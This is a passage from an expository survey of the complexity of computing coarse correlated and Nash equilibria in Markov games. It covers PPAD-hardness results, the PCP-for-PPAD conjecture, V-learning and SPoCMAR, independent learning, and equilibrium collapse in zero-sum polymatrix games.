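A Markov game is turn-based if, in each state, one player's action alone determines everyone's rewards and the next state. The keep-or-send game is an example. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that there is a constant $\varepsilon>0$ for which finding a perfect $\varepsilon$-CCE is PPAD-hard in two-player turn-based games with discount factor $1/2$. They scale values to lie between $-1$ and $1$, so a constant $\varepsilon$ is a fixed fraction of the payoff range.

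They proved a weaker result for non-perfect equilibria, which need to satisfy the inequality only on average over the initial state. Finding one is PPAD-hard if the error is at most $c/S$, where $c$ is a constant and $S$ is the number of states. Their theorem for constant error relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Farina and colleagues report that Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2023) and Hansen and Nie (2025) also proved hardness using turn-based games.

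Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that algorithms can find a Nash equilibrium with constant error in quasipolynomial time, roughly $n^{\log n}$, in a one-shot game with a fixed number of players. A quasipolynomial-time algorithm for perfect stationary CCE with constant error would yield one for every problem in PPAD. So at this accuracy, a stationary CCE of a two-player Markov game appears harder to find than a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game.

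Daskalakis and colleagues give their proof for Nash equilibria, but it extends to CCEs because the players take turns. In each state of a turn-based game, only the acting player's action has any effect, so the only part of a stationary correlated policy that matters is that player's action probabilities. If the players instead randomise independently with the same probabilities, every value and every deviation payoff stays the same. The resulting product policy therefore satisfies the CCE inequalities exactly when the original does, and for a product policy those are the Nash inequalities. An algorithm that finds a stationary CCE in a turn-based game thus also finds a stationary Nash equilibrium.

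Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the Nash equilibrium is hard to find by encoding a generalised circuit in the game. Its variables take values between 0 and 1, and each gate constrains one variable in terms of others. For instance, a gate may require its output to be within $\varepsilon$ of the sum of its inputs, capped at 1. If the gates formed no loops, one could compute the values in order. With loops, a solution still exists by Brouwer's theorem, but it may be hard to find. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) proves that finding a solution is PPAD-complete for every constant $\varepsilon$ below $1/6$ and possible in polynomial time for every constant $\varepsilon$ from $1/6$ upwards.

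The keep-or-send game already behaves like a small circuit with a loop. Let a player's variable be its probability of sending. Player 1 prefers to send when player 2's variable is low, so player 1's variable is the NOT of player 2's. Player 2 prefers to send when player 1's variable is high, so player 2's variable copies player 1's. Together, the two gates require each variable to equal its own negation, so neither variable can be 0 or 1. In the only equilibrium, both variables are at their thresholds.

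The reduction does this for an arbitrary circuit. Each variable becomes a state in which one player chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the variable's value is the probability of action 1. Each gate becomes a gadget, a group of a constant number of states whose rewards and transitions make any output other than the gate's correct one unprofitable. Transitions between gadgets follow the wiring of the circuit, so the output of one gate is an input to the next. The action probabilities in a perfect equilibrium with a small enough error directly give the circuit's solution.

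With only two players, different gadgets can require conflicting rewards for the same player, which would not happen if each state had its own player. To prevent these conflicts, Daskalakis and colleagues first rewrite the circuit as an equivalent one that satisfies a colouring condition.

### One player controls every transition

The turn-based proof leaves open whether stationary CCEs are hard to compute only when they give Nash equilibria. Single-controller games are a natural place to look for an answer. In these games, every player can affect the rewards, but only one player, the controller, affects the next state. Correlation can matter here, so a CCE need not give a Nash equilibrium.

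Two special cases also gave reason to expect these games to be easy. If the controller's actions affect no rewards, the other players can compute a CCE separately in each state, and the controller then solves an ordinary Markov decision process. Efficient algorithms also exist for single-controller games with equilibrium collapse, meaning that the players' marginals of any CCE form a Nash equilibrium.

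Farina and colleagues nevertheless proved in July 2026 that finding a perfect stationary CCE is PPAD-complete in two-player single-controller games. Two actions per state are enough, the discount factor can be any constant from $1/16$ up to but not including 1, and the error can be a small constant. Their proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a simplified circuit problem in which every variable is 0, 1 or undecided. It has three kinds of gate:

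- NOT reverses an input of 0 or 1.
- OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if both inputs are 0.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. Both outputs copy an input of 0 or 1. If the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

NOT and OR allow any output when their inputs are undecided, so without PURIFY one could solve every circuit by leaving all its variables undecided.

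The game has two players, a controller and a reward player. Each circuit variable $u$ becomes a state in which both players choose 0 or 1. Let $q_u$ be the probability that the controller plays 1, and $p_u$ the probability that the reward player does. The variable is 0 if $p_u\le1/4$, 1 if $p_u\ge3/4$, and undecided in between. In state $u$, the controller gets a reward of 1 whenever the reward player plays 1, and the reward player gets 1 whenever the two actions match. The game also has sinks, which are states it never leaves and where the controller gets a fixed reward at every step.

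With a discount factor of $1/16$ and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the state for $u$ is worth between $\tfrac{15}{16}p_u$ and $\tfrac{15}{16}p_u+\tfrac1{16}$ to the controller. The controller's value for a state therefore indicates whether the variable is 0 or 1. Each gate uses this by offering the controller a choice between the state of an input variable and a sink:

| State | Controller plays 0 | Controller plays 1 |
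|---|---|---|
| Output of NOT | Input's state | Sink worth $1/2$ |
| Output of OR | Sink worth $21/64$ | Either input's state, with probability $1/2$ each |
| First output of PURIFY | Sink worth $89/128$ | Input's state |
| Second output of PURIFY | Sink worth $39/128$ | Input's state |

In a NOT gate, if the input is 0, the input's state is worth at most $19/64$, so the controller prefers the sink worth $1/2$ and plays 1. If the input is 1, the input's state is worth at least $45/64$, so the controller plays 0. The two PURIFY sinks create different thresholds, so the first output is 0 whenever the input's $p_u$ is at most $2/3$, and the second is 1 whenever $p_u$ is at least $1/3$. Every value of $p_u$ satisfies at least one of these conditions, so at least one output is always decided.

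The next gate takes the reward player's probability as the variable's value, so the controller's preference has to determine that probability. Doing this takes two steps, and each has to work even if the players' actions are strongly correlated.

The **controller-forcing gadget** makes the controller's choice nearly certain. The controller's own action doesn't affect its immediate reward, so it cares only about the continuation values of its two actions. Suppose action 1 has the higher continuation value by at least $1/256$, but the controller plays it with probability $q_v$ below $15/16$. Switching to action 1 would then gain at least

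$$(1-q_v)\cdot\frac1{16}\cdot\frac1{256}\ >\ \frac1{65{,}536}.$$

This cannot happen in a perfect CCE with an error below $1/65{,}536$, so $q_v$ is at least $15/16$. If action 0 is better by the same margin, $q_v$ is at most $1/16$.

The **copy gadget** passes this choice to the reward player. Suppose the controller plays 1 with probability at least $15/16$, but the reward player does so with probability at most $3/4$. The controller must then play 1 while the reward player plays 0 at least $3/16$ of the time. They both play 0 at most $1/16$ of the time. By always playing 1 in this state, the reward player would gain all the matches in the first case and lose those in the second, so it would match at least $1/8$ more often. It can't affect the transitions, and discounting limits any later loss to $1/16$. The net gain is at least

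$$\frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac18-\frac1{16}=\frac7{128},$$

which is far more than the allowed error. The reward player must therefore play 1 with probability above $3/4$. The same argument applies with 0 and 1 exchanged.

Both arguments use only each player's own action probabilities and the gain from ignoring the shared signal, which the definition of a CCE limits. Neither assumes that the players randomise independently, or that they would still be in equilibrium if they did.

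Farina and colleagues confirm with a three-gate example that equilibrium play can still be correlated. In one state, a shared signal tells both players to play 0 with probability $4/5$ and 1 with probability $1/5$, so they always match, and the policy is an exact perfect CCE. If the players randomised independently with the same probabilities, they would match only $17/25$ of the time, and the reward player could raise this to $4/5$ by always playing 0. Independent play is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, although the correlated policy still gives a correct solution of the circuit.

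The result also limits how one could prove that stationary CCEs exist. In 1989, Hart and Schmeidler used linear-programming duality instead of a fixed-point theorem to prove that every one-shot game has a correlated equilibrium. Farina and colleagues argue that a proof for stationary CCEs based on duality or a contraction is unlikely, because it would imply that every problem in PPAD also belongs to PLS, the class of problems that local search can solve by repeatedly improving a score. So there may be no simpler proof than Fink's, which uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a stationary Nash equilibrium, and therefore a stationary CCE, exists.

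### Why one shared seed makes the problem easy

In the same single-controller games, the players can efficiently find a CCE if they can draw a shared random seed once, before play starts. The seed determines a stationary policy for each player to follow throughout the game.

In the fish-stock game, suppose the seed chooses permanent restraint with probability $1/4$ and permanent harvesting with probability $3/4$. A player who obeys it gets an expected payoff of $\tfrac14\cdot4+\tfrac34\cdot1=1.75$, while one who ignores it and always harvests still gets only 1.5. This policy is a CCE, although one that draws a fresh signal every season with the same probabilities is not. The expected payoff is now an average over the seeds, so both sides of the CCE inequality are linear in the seed's distribution. The one-shot theory therefore applies again, with stationary policies in place of actions.

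There are exponentially many deterministic stationary policies, so writing out this one-shot game and solving a linear program would take too long. Instead, the players can use no-regret learning, in which each player adjusts its policy over many rounds so that its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If every player succeeds, they can form an approximate CCE by using a shared seed to pick a round at random and all playing their policies from that round.

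This learning is efficient with a single controller because only the controller's policy affects how often the game visits each state. The controller can choose its occupancy measure from a set defined by linear constraints, and its payoff is linear in that choice. Once the visit frequencies are fixed, every other player's payoff is linear in its own policy, so each player faces a standard linear learning problem. With several controllers, the visit frequencies depend on more than one player's policy, and the problem no longer separates in this way. Earlier work has shown that no-regret learning is intractable in several kinds of Markov game.

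Besides not being Markov, the seed-based policy protects only against stationary deviations. Suppose two players repeat matching pennies, where one wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the seed independently fixes which side each player shows for the whole game. No plan fixed in advance beats this policy, but a player who sees the opponent's first move can win every later round.

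### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

The circuit argument is harder to apply to non-perfect equilibria because their error is averaged over starting states. If the starting state is uniformly random, an average error of 0.001 allows a gain of 0.1 from 1% of the states, and the gates in those states may give wrong outputs. In general, a constant error allows a constant fraction of the gates to fail. If the error is instead $c/S$ for a small enough constant $c$, a gain of 0.1 from even one state would exceed it, so every gate must work. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore needed no conjecture in this case.

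The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is that the circuit problem stays hard under exactly these conditions. It is usually stated as follows: for some constants $\varepsilon>0$ and $\delta>0$, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy a fraction $1-\delta$ of a generalised circuit's gates, each up to an error of $\varepsilon$. It is named after the PCP theorem for NP, which implies that satisfying almost all the constraints in some problems is as hard as satisfying all of them. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed the conjecture in 2016, hoping to show that computing approximate Nash equilibria of two-player one-shot games requires quasipolynomial time. Rubinstein soon proved that another way, but the conjecture turned out to be useful for other problems.

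Averaging causes a further difficulty in single-controller games, because a reward player who ignores the signal gains in states where the copy gadget has failed but may lose in states where the signal keeps the two actions matched. These losses can cancel the gains. Farina and colleagues therefore give the controller a small bonus when the actions differ. If correlation hides failures of the copy gadget, the controller can profit by keeping its action probabilities but randomising privately, which leaves the transitions unchanged and makes mismatches more frequent. So when enough copies have failed, at least one of the two players has a profitable deviation. The argument proves hardness for errors below a constant multiple of $1/S^2$ without assuming a conjecture, and for constant errors if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds.

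Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, describe two objections to results that rest on this conjecture. The conjecture might be false, or a direct proof might make it unnecessary, as happened with two-player games. They answered the second objection for one problem, finding an equilibrium with constant error in markets where buyers accept slightly suboptimal purchases. For a broad class of such markets, this problem is PPAD-hard if and only if the conjecture is true.

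On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), it was one of 372 results published together. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists it as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

"Quasilinear" matters because the literature contains several versions of the conjecture. Babichenko and his co-authors originally asked for a reduction from End-of-Line that enlarges the problem only by logarithmic factors. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof of this version, but still states its own result as conditional on the conjecture. Daskalakis and colleagues assume only that the problem is PPAD-hard, which any polynomial-time reduction would establish. The quasilinear version implies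 this weaker assumption.

Farina and colleagues assume a version of the conjecture about Pure-Circuit, in which every variable is an input to exactly one gate. Deligkas and colleagues proved that this version is equivalent to the one about generalised circuits. Their Pure-Circuit uses NAND gates in place of NOT and OR, but Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos point out that small groups of gates from one set can simulate gates from the other, so the conjecture stays equivalent, though the value of $\delta$ may change.

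If OpenAI's proof is correct, two hardness results for constant errors no longer need the conjecture as an assumption:

- In two-player turn-based games with discount factor $1/2$, finding a non-perfect stationary Nash equilibrium or CCE is PPAD-hard.
- In two-player single-controller games with any constant discount factor of at least $1/16$, finding a non-perfect stationary CCE is PPAD-hard.

The matching results for perfect equilibria never depended on it.

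Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give polynomial-time algorithms for generalised circuits when more than $1/5$ of the gates may fail and, when more than $1/8$ may fail, for the version of Pure-Circuit that Farina and colleagues use. The algorithms delete a limited number of variables or gates to break the circuit into small pieces, then solve each piece by exhaustive search. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, the constant $\delta$ in the conjecture can be at most $1/5$ for generalised circuits and $1/8$ for that version of Pure-Circuit.

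## Equilibria that use time, history or shared randomness

Stationary CCEs are hard to compute because the players must use the same rule at every step. If the rules can change with the time step, a CCE of a known game takes polynomial time to compute. Efficient algorithms also exist for unknown games with many players, but they rely on shared randomness. When players learn without any coordination, the problem is again as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

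### Backward induction

Suppose the fish-stock game lasts two seasons and each player's payoff is the sum of its rewards. In the second season, a Full stock has no future value, so the players face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Harvesting earns 1 more than restraining, whatever the other player does. If a player ignores the shared signal and always harvests, its expected gain equals the probability that the signal recommends restraint. That probability must be zero in a CCE, so the only CCE is mutual harvesting, and a Full stock at the start of the second season is worth 1 to each player.

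In the first season, mutual restraint now pays $2+1=3$, because it keeps the stock Full. The other outcomes leave it Empty, so their payoffs stay the same:

| First season | Other restrains | Other harvests |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Harvest** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the row player switches to always harvesting, its payoff changes only when it would have restrained against a harvester, rising from 0 to 1. A CCE must therefore give that outcome probability 0, and by symmetry also the outcome with the roles reversed. Switching to always restraining never helps. So the players can restrain together with any probability $q$ and harvest together otherwise, which is worth $1+2q$ to each. The solutions form a single interval, whereas the stationary game had none strictly between $q=0$ and $q=1/2$. Maximising the total payoff with a linear program gives $q=1$, so both players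 restrain in the first season and then harvest.

The same procedure works for any known game with $H$ steps and $S$ states. For each state and step, the algorithm solves a linear program to find a CCE of the stage game, then uses the players' payoffs as continuation values for the previous step. This takes $HS$ linear programs. The result is a perfect CCE. A deviator gains nothing by remembering the past, because the players draw a fresh signal at every step and earlier play doesn't help predict it.

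The method also works for discounted games if they are cut off at a distant final step, a result Daskalakis and colleagues treat as folklore. It guarantees an approximate equilibrium, but not one with a high value. With the original discount factor of 0.5, mutual restraint in the first of two seasons is worth only 2.5, so both players harvest immediately. The same happens with any finite number of seasons, so backward induction never finds the stationary equilibrium worth 4.

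### The curse of multiagents

Backward induction is still subject to the curse of multiagents, because each linear program needs a variable for every joint action. Ten players with five actions each have 50 individual actions in total but $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions.

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best earlier bound for players who have to learn an unknown general-sum game by playing it was of order $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes (complete runs of the game). The paper's algorithm replaces the product with $A=\max_i A_i$, the largest number of actions any one player has, which is 5 for the ten players above.

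### V-learning

In V-learning, each player estimates its own value for each state at each step, but not the values of joint actions. It chooses actions by running a separate adversarial bandit algorithm for each state and step. This is a no-regret algorithm that uses only the payoff of the chosen action. Its guarantee holds even if the payoffs change arbitrarily, which matters because the other players are also changing their policies.

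All value estimates start at the highest possible value. When a player reaches state $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, it does the following:

1. It draws an action from its current policy for that state and step, then observes its own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It updates its value estimate to $(1-\alpha_t)V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big)$, capped at the highest possible value.
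3. It passes $r+V_{h+1}(s')$, rescaled, to the bandit algorithm as the payoff of the chosen action, and the bandit algorithm updates the policy.

The bonus $\beta_t$ shrinks as visits accumulate, so rarely visited states keep high estimates, which encourages the players to explore them. The learning rate $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$ gives more weight to recent visits, when the estimates for the next step were more accurate. In a two-step game, the first three visits to a state get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

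The players' final policies need not form an equilibrium. To play the CCE, the players retrace how the value estimates arose. They first pick a past episode at random, say episode 90. They then use the weights above to choose one of the visits to the current state before episode 90, and play the policies they had on that visit. If that visit was in episode 40, they choose only among visits before episode 40 at the next step, and so on.

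This output policy is not Markov, because the episode number that the players carry forward depends on the states they have passed through. It is also correlated, because all the players must choose the same past visit, which they can do if they share one random seed before playing the finished policy. While learning, they need no shared randomness or communication, and they don't have to see each other's actions or rewards.

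Jin and colleagues proved that V-learning finds an $\varepsilon$-CCE within about

$$\frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The number of players appears only inside a logarithm. With a bandit algorithm that also guards against swapping one action for another, V-learning finds a correlated equilibrium, at the cost of another factor of $A$. No algorithm can need fewer than order $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so the bound for CCE is within a factor of about $H^2$ of the best possible.

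Two other groups (Song and co-authors, and Mao and Başar) independently reached similar results with one more factor of $H$. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives $H^6$ for V-learning itself, which is what one gets by counting single steps instead of episodes.

V-learning still keeps separate estimates for every state, so the number of samples it needs grows with $S$. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) combines decentralised learning with function approximation to handle larger state spaces.

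### SPoCMAR

V-learning updates all steps at once, so the payoffs its bandit algorithms receive keep shifting as the values of later steps change. SPoCMAR, by Daskalakis and colleagues, avoids this by learning the later steps first, as in backward induction. It outputs a time-dependent Markov CCE.

The difficulty is that players in an unknown game can't start at a late step. They have to reach it by playing from the beginning. SPoCMAR therefore keeps a list of the state-step pairs that it knows how to reach, with a stored policy that reaches each one reasonably often. It proceeds in stages:

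1. For each step $h$ from $H$ down to 1, the players follow each stored policy for $h-1$ steps, then let their bandit algorithms choose the action at step $h$. They also do this after playing at random for $h-1$ steps.
2. For each listed pair, they average the observed reward plus the value already computed for the next state. Their policy for that pair is to repeat one of the joint actions they took there in this stage, chosen uniformly at random. Pairs not on the list get the highest possible value.
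3. They play the resulting policy from the start many times. If it often reaches pairs that are not on the list, they add those pairs and begin another stage. Otherwise, they stop and output the policy.

There are at most $HS$ pairs to add, so the process ends after at most $HS+1$ stages. The inflated values can make a deviation look better than it is, but a profitable deviation still looks profitable. The final policy rarely reaches a pair with an inflated value, so the estimate of what the players get by obeying is accurate.

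The players need shared randomness throughout, because the policies they replay while learning are already correlated. Each player stores only its own past actions, so the players use a shared random number to choose which past occasion they all repeat.

| Algorithm | Episodes, up to logarithms | Output | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | CCE that depends on past states | One seed, after learning |
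| SPoCMAR | $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ | Time-dependent Markov CCE | During and after learning |

Requiring a Markov policy greatly increases the bound on the number of episodes. In a game with 10 steps, 100 states, ten players with five actions each, and values that range up to 10, a target error of 1 gives a bound of $5\times10^7$ episodes for V-learning and $5\times10^{16}$ for SPoCMAR, ignoring constants and logarithms. The older bound, which is exponential in the number of players, is about $10^{15}$, and SPoCMAR's is lower only with thirteen or more players. These are upper bounds, and the algorithms may need far fewer episodes in practice.

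Later work has made the error fall faster when players receive exact values for all their actions after each round. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2025) gives an algorithm whose error after $T$ rounds is of order $\log T/T$, which matches the best rate for correlated equilibria in its dependence on $T$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes about 650 rounds at this rate, compared with 10,000 at the more common rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The result doesn't replace V-learning's bound for unknown games, where players must estimate these values.

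### Players with no coordination

In a one-shot game, no-regret learners need no shared randomness for their average play to approach a CCE. In Markov games, the shared seed would likewise be unnecessary if the policies that players use while running V-learning already gave each of them low regret.

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) showed in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that this hope fails. A player's regret over $T$ episodes is the most it could have gained in total by using one fixed policy, possibly history-dependent, in every episode. Players who learn independently use a product policy in each episode. If everyone's regret is at most $\varepsilon T$, the uniform mixture of these $T$ policies is an $\varepsilon$-CCE. Foster and colleagues call such a CCE sparse because it mixes relatively few product policies.

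Many CCEs are not sparse. A policy that uses a new shared coin toss at each of 20 steps may be a mixture of $2^{20}$ product policies, one for each sequence of tosses. After $K$ episodes, V-learning's output can be a mixture of as many as $K^{KHS+1}$ product policies.

Unless P = PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sparse CCE made up of polynomially many product Markov policies, even in two-player games. The allowed error is inverse polynomial in the size of the game. This holds even if the algorithm knows the whole game and controls both players, so it also holds for players who learn independently. In particular, V-learning can't guarantee low regret during its learning phase unless P = PPAD.

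The proof uses a game in which players repeat, many times, a one-shot game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find. Suppose they follow a mixture of $T$ product Markov policies. A deviating player doesn't know which of the $T$ policies is in use, but can learn to predict the opponent by giving more weight to the policies that predicted past moves well. After roughly $\log T$ rounds, up to factors that depend on the error, the deviator can predict the opponent accurately and play a best response from then on. If the mixture is an approximate CCE, this deviation gains almost nothing, so at some point in one of the $T$ policies the players must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. An algorithm can find it by checking every state, step and policy. A fast algorithm for sparse CCE would therefore give a fast algorithm for Nash equilibrium.

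This argument fails if the product policies can depend on history, because the opponent could notice the deviation and punish it. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third player, the kibitzer. In every round, the kibitzer names one of the other two players and proposes an action for that player. The kibitzer receives whatever the named player would have gained by switching to that action, and the named player loses the same amount.

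For example, suppose both players restrain in a one-season fish-stock game. The kibitzer can propose harvesting to either of them and earn $3-2=1$. If both harvest, no proposal earns more than 0. The kibitzer can profit whenever the other two players are not in a Nash equilibrium, and they can't punish it because it can secure at least 0 whatever they do. In a sparse CCE, the other players must therefore be close to a Nash equilibrium in a substantial fraction of rounds.

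With this construction, finding a sparse CCE is hard for three players even if the policies may depend on history, as long as a polynomial-size circuit can compute them. This result needs the slightly stronger assumption that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem in PPAD. Foster and colleagues leave the two-player case open. Repeating a hard game would not be enough to prove hardness for two players, because a polynomial-time algorithm can find Nash equilibria of repeated two-player games.

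The other main result is a statistical lower bound for unknown games, and it assumes nothing about PPAD. With $m+1$ players, any algorithm that finds a CCE in the form of a mixture of product policies needs at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ queries, unless the mixture contains exponentially many policies. This holds for an error of order $1/m$, even if each query returns the exact rewards and transition probabilities for a joint action of the algorithm's choice. The numbers of states, steps and actions per player in the hard games are all polynomial in $m$. V-learning can therefore find a CCE of the same games in polynomially many episodes, so the exponential lower bound comes from requiring the mixture to be sparse.

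With shared randomness, players can have low regret. They can run V-learning for the first $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ episodes (10,000 out of a million) and play its output for the rest. Each player's regret is then at most of order $T^{2/3}$ times a polynomial in the size of the game.

Another way to weaken the requirement is to count only the gains from Markov deviations. Foster and colleagues show the difference with a two-step game in which every Markov policy earns 1/2 against a certain opponent, while a policy that remembers the first step earns 3/4. They credit Erez and co-authors with an independent learning algorithm that has low regret against Markov deviations. But *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) cites a 2025 version of that work, describes its guarantee as limited to games in which players don't affect each other's transitions,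 and lists the general case as an open problem.

### Independent learning in discounted games

The hard games of Foster and colleagues need many steps so that a deviator has time to identify the policy in use. Discounting effectively shortens the game because late steps add little to the total reward. Yorulmaz and colleagues used this to design an independent learning algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ for a fixed discount factor and number of players. It finds a sparse CCE of any general-sum game without shared randomness, and the equilibrium holds even against history-dependent deviations.

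The algorithm has to deal with the fact that a deviator's chances of reaching each later state depend on the other players' earlier actions. If those actions change quickly, a player can't tell which later situations matter most. The players therefore adjust their policies slowly at early steps and quickly at late ones. Over $T$ episodes, the step size at step $h$ is proportional to

$$T^{-\alpha_h},\qquad \alpha_h=\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}.$$

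In a two-step game with $T=10^7$, this gives $10^{-4}$ at the first step and $10^{-1}$ at the second. The resulting error is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, so the number of episodes needed for a given error grows exponentially with $H$. A discounted game needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, so the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

The bound is still far from practical. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a target error of 0.01, nine steps are enough, but the players would need about $3\times10^{21}$ episodes even if the constant in the bound were 1. Yorulmaz and colleagues ran the algorithm for 1,000 episodes in four small test games and report that the error fell much sooner than the bound guarantees.

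That version assumes each player learns the exact values of its own actions after every episode. If players see only the states they visit and their own actions and rewards, the guarantee also requires that a little random exploration by everyone reaches every state with at least some fixed probability. A game in which one early harvest permanently closes off some states may fail this condition.

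Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved a lower bound for sparse CCEs, which are mixtures of polynomially many product policies. Under the assumption ETH for PPAD, for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sparse CCE of every two-player discounted game to a certain inverse-polynomial accuracy. The theorem covers only sparse CCEs, although their conclusion describes it as hardness of computing a CCE in general. Backward induction still computes a CCE that uses fresh shared signals in polynomial time.

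The proof again repeats a hard one-shot game with $n$ actions per player, but only about $\log n$ times. With more repetitions, discounting would shrink the last payoffs below any inverse-polynomial error. In so few rounds, a deviator can learn only enough to rule out policies that are a constant distance from equilibrium. Quasi-polynomial algorithms already find two-player Nash equilibria with constant error, so the proof needs an assumption about exact running times rather than ordinary PPAD-hardness.

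### Does ETH for PPAD survive?

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed ETH for PPAD in 2016, the hypothesis that solving End-of-Line takes time $2^{\widetilde\Omega(n)}$, where $n$ is the size of the circuits that describe the network and the tilde allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent. Rubinstein proved that if it is true, finding a Nash equilibrium with a certain constant error in a two-player game with $n$ actions takes time $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$, which is more than polynomial.

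The name comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. ETH held that this takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of

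$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent is only about a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ smaller than $n$. According to the same paper's estimate, algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

The new algorithms do not refute ETH for PPAD in its original form. Deng and colleagues point out that these algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which the tilde in the hypothesis's lower bound already allows.

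Yorulmaz and colleagues, however, write the assumption without the tilde, as $2^{\Omega(n)}$. That version is now false, because the condition for being a solution to End-of-Line can be written as a 3-SAT problem whose number of variables is at most proportional to the size of the circuits, and the new algorithms then find a solution in time $2^{o(n)}$. The lower bound for discounted games still holds under the weaker, original assumption, because it uses the assumption only through Rubinstein's theorem, which needs just that form.

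A larger improvement for 3-SAT, such as an algorithm that runs in time $2^{n^{0.99}}$, would refute the original form too. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that the new algorithms don't save a fixed power of $n$ in the exponent. The older Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out such savings, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, consider it still plausible. Even a proof of that hypothesis would not establish ETH for PPAD, because End-of-Line could be much easier than 3-SAT.

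## Games in which a correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium

In some games, players in a CCE can drop the shared signal, keep the same action frequencies and still be in equilibrium. If the players in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example ignore the mediator in this way, each plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. This fails in the fish-stock game, where a fresh shared coin gives a CCE but private coins don't give an equilibrium.

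A Markov game has equilibrium collapse if the players' marginals of any CCE form a Nash equilibrium. Player $i$'s marginal of a correlated policy $\sigma$ is the probability with which $\sigma$ recommends each of its actions,

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}\mid s).$$

Collapse is useful because a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in time-dependent policies takes only polynomial time to compute, and in a game with collapse, the marginals of that CCE form a Nash equilibrium.

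### Pairwise games whose payoffs sum to zero

In a polymatrix game, the players form a network and each pair of neighbours plays a two-player game. A player chooses one action, uses it against all its neighbours, and receives the sum of the results:

$$u_i(a)=\sum_{j\ne i}u_{ij}(a_i,a_j).$$

The game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero for every joint action. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) gives the example of fashion. A conformist gets 1 for each neighbour whose colour it matches, and a rebel gets 1 for each neighbour whose colour it doesn't. If every link joins a conformist to a rebel, the two payoffs on each link add up to 1. The total is then constant, and subtracting a constant from the payoffs makes it zero.

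Cai, Candogan and co-authors proved in 2016 that one-shot zero-sum polymatrix games have equilibrium collapse. A short argument shows why. Let $\sigma$ be an $\varepsilon$-CCE of a game with $n$ players, and let $\pi$ be the product of its marginals. A player who ignores the signal and plays $b$ expects

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb E_{a_j\sim\pi_j}\big[u_{ij}(b,a_j)\big].$$

Each term involves only one other player, so correlation among the others makes no difference. The deviation pays the same against $\sigma$ as against $\pi$. Let $B_i$ be the most that player $i$ can get this way. Because $\sigma$ is an $\varepsilon$-CCE, $B_i\le u_i(\sigma)+\varepsilon$. Adding this up over the players, and using the fact that their payoffs under $\sigma$ sum to zero, gives

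$$\sum_{i=1}^n B_i\ \le\ n\varepsilon.$$

The payoffs under $\pi$ also sum to zero, so subtracting them changes nothing:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(B_i-u_i(\pi)\big)\ \le\ n\varepsilon.$$

Each bracket is the most that one player can gain by deviating from $\pi$. None is negative, so none exceeds $n\varepsilon$, and $\pi$ is an $n\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. With five players, a CCE with error 0.01 gives a Nash equilibrium with error at most 0.05.

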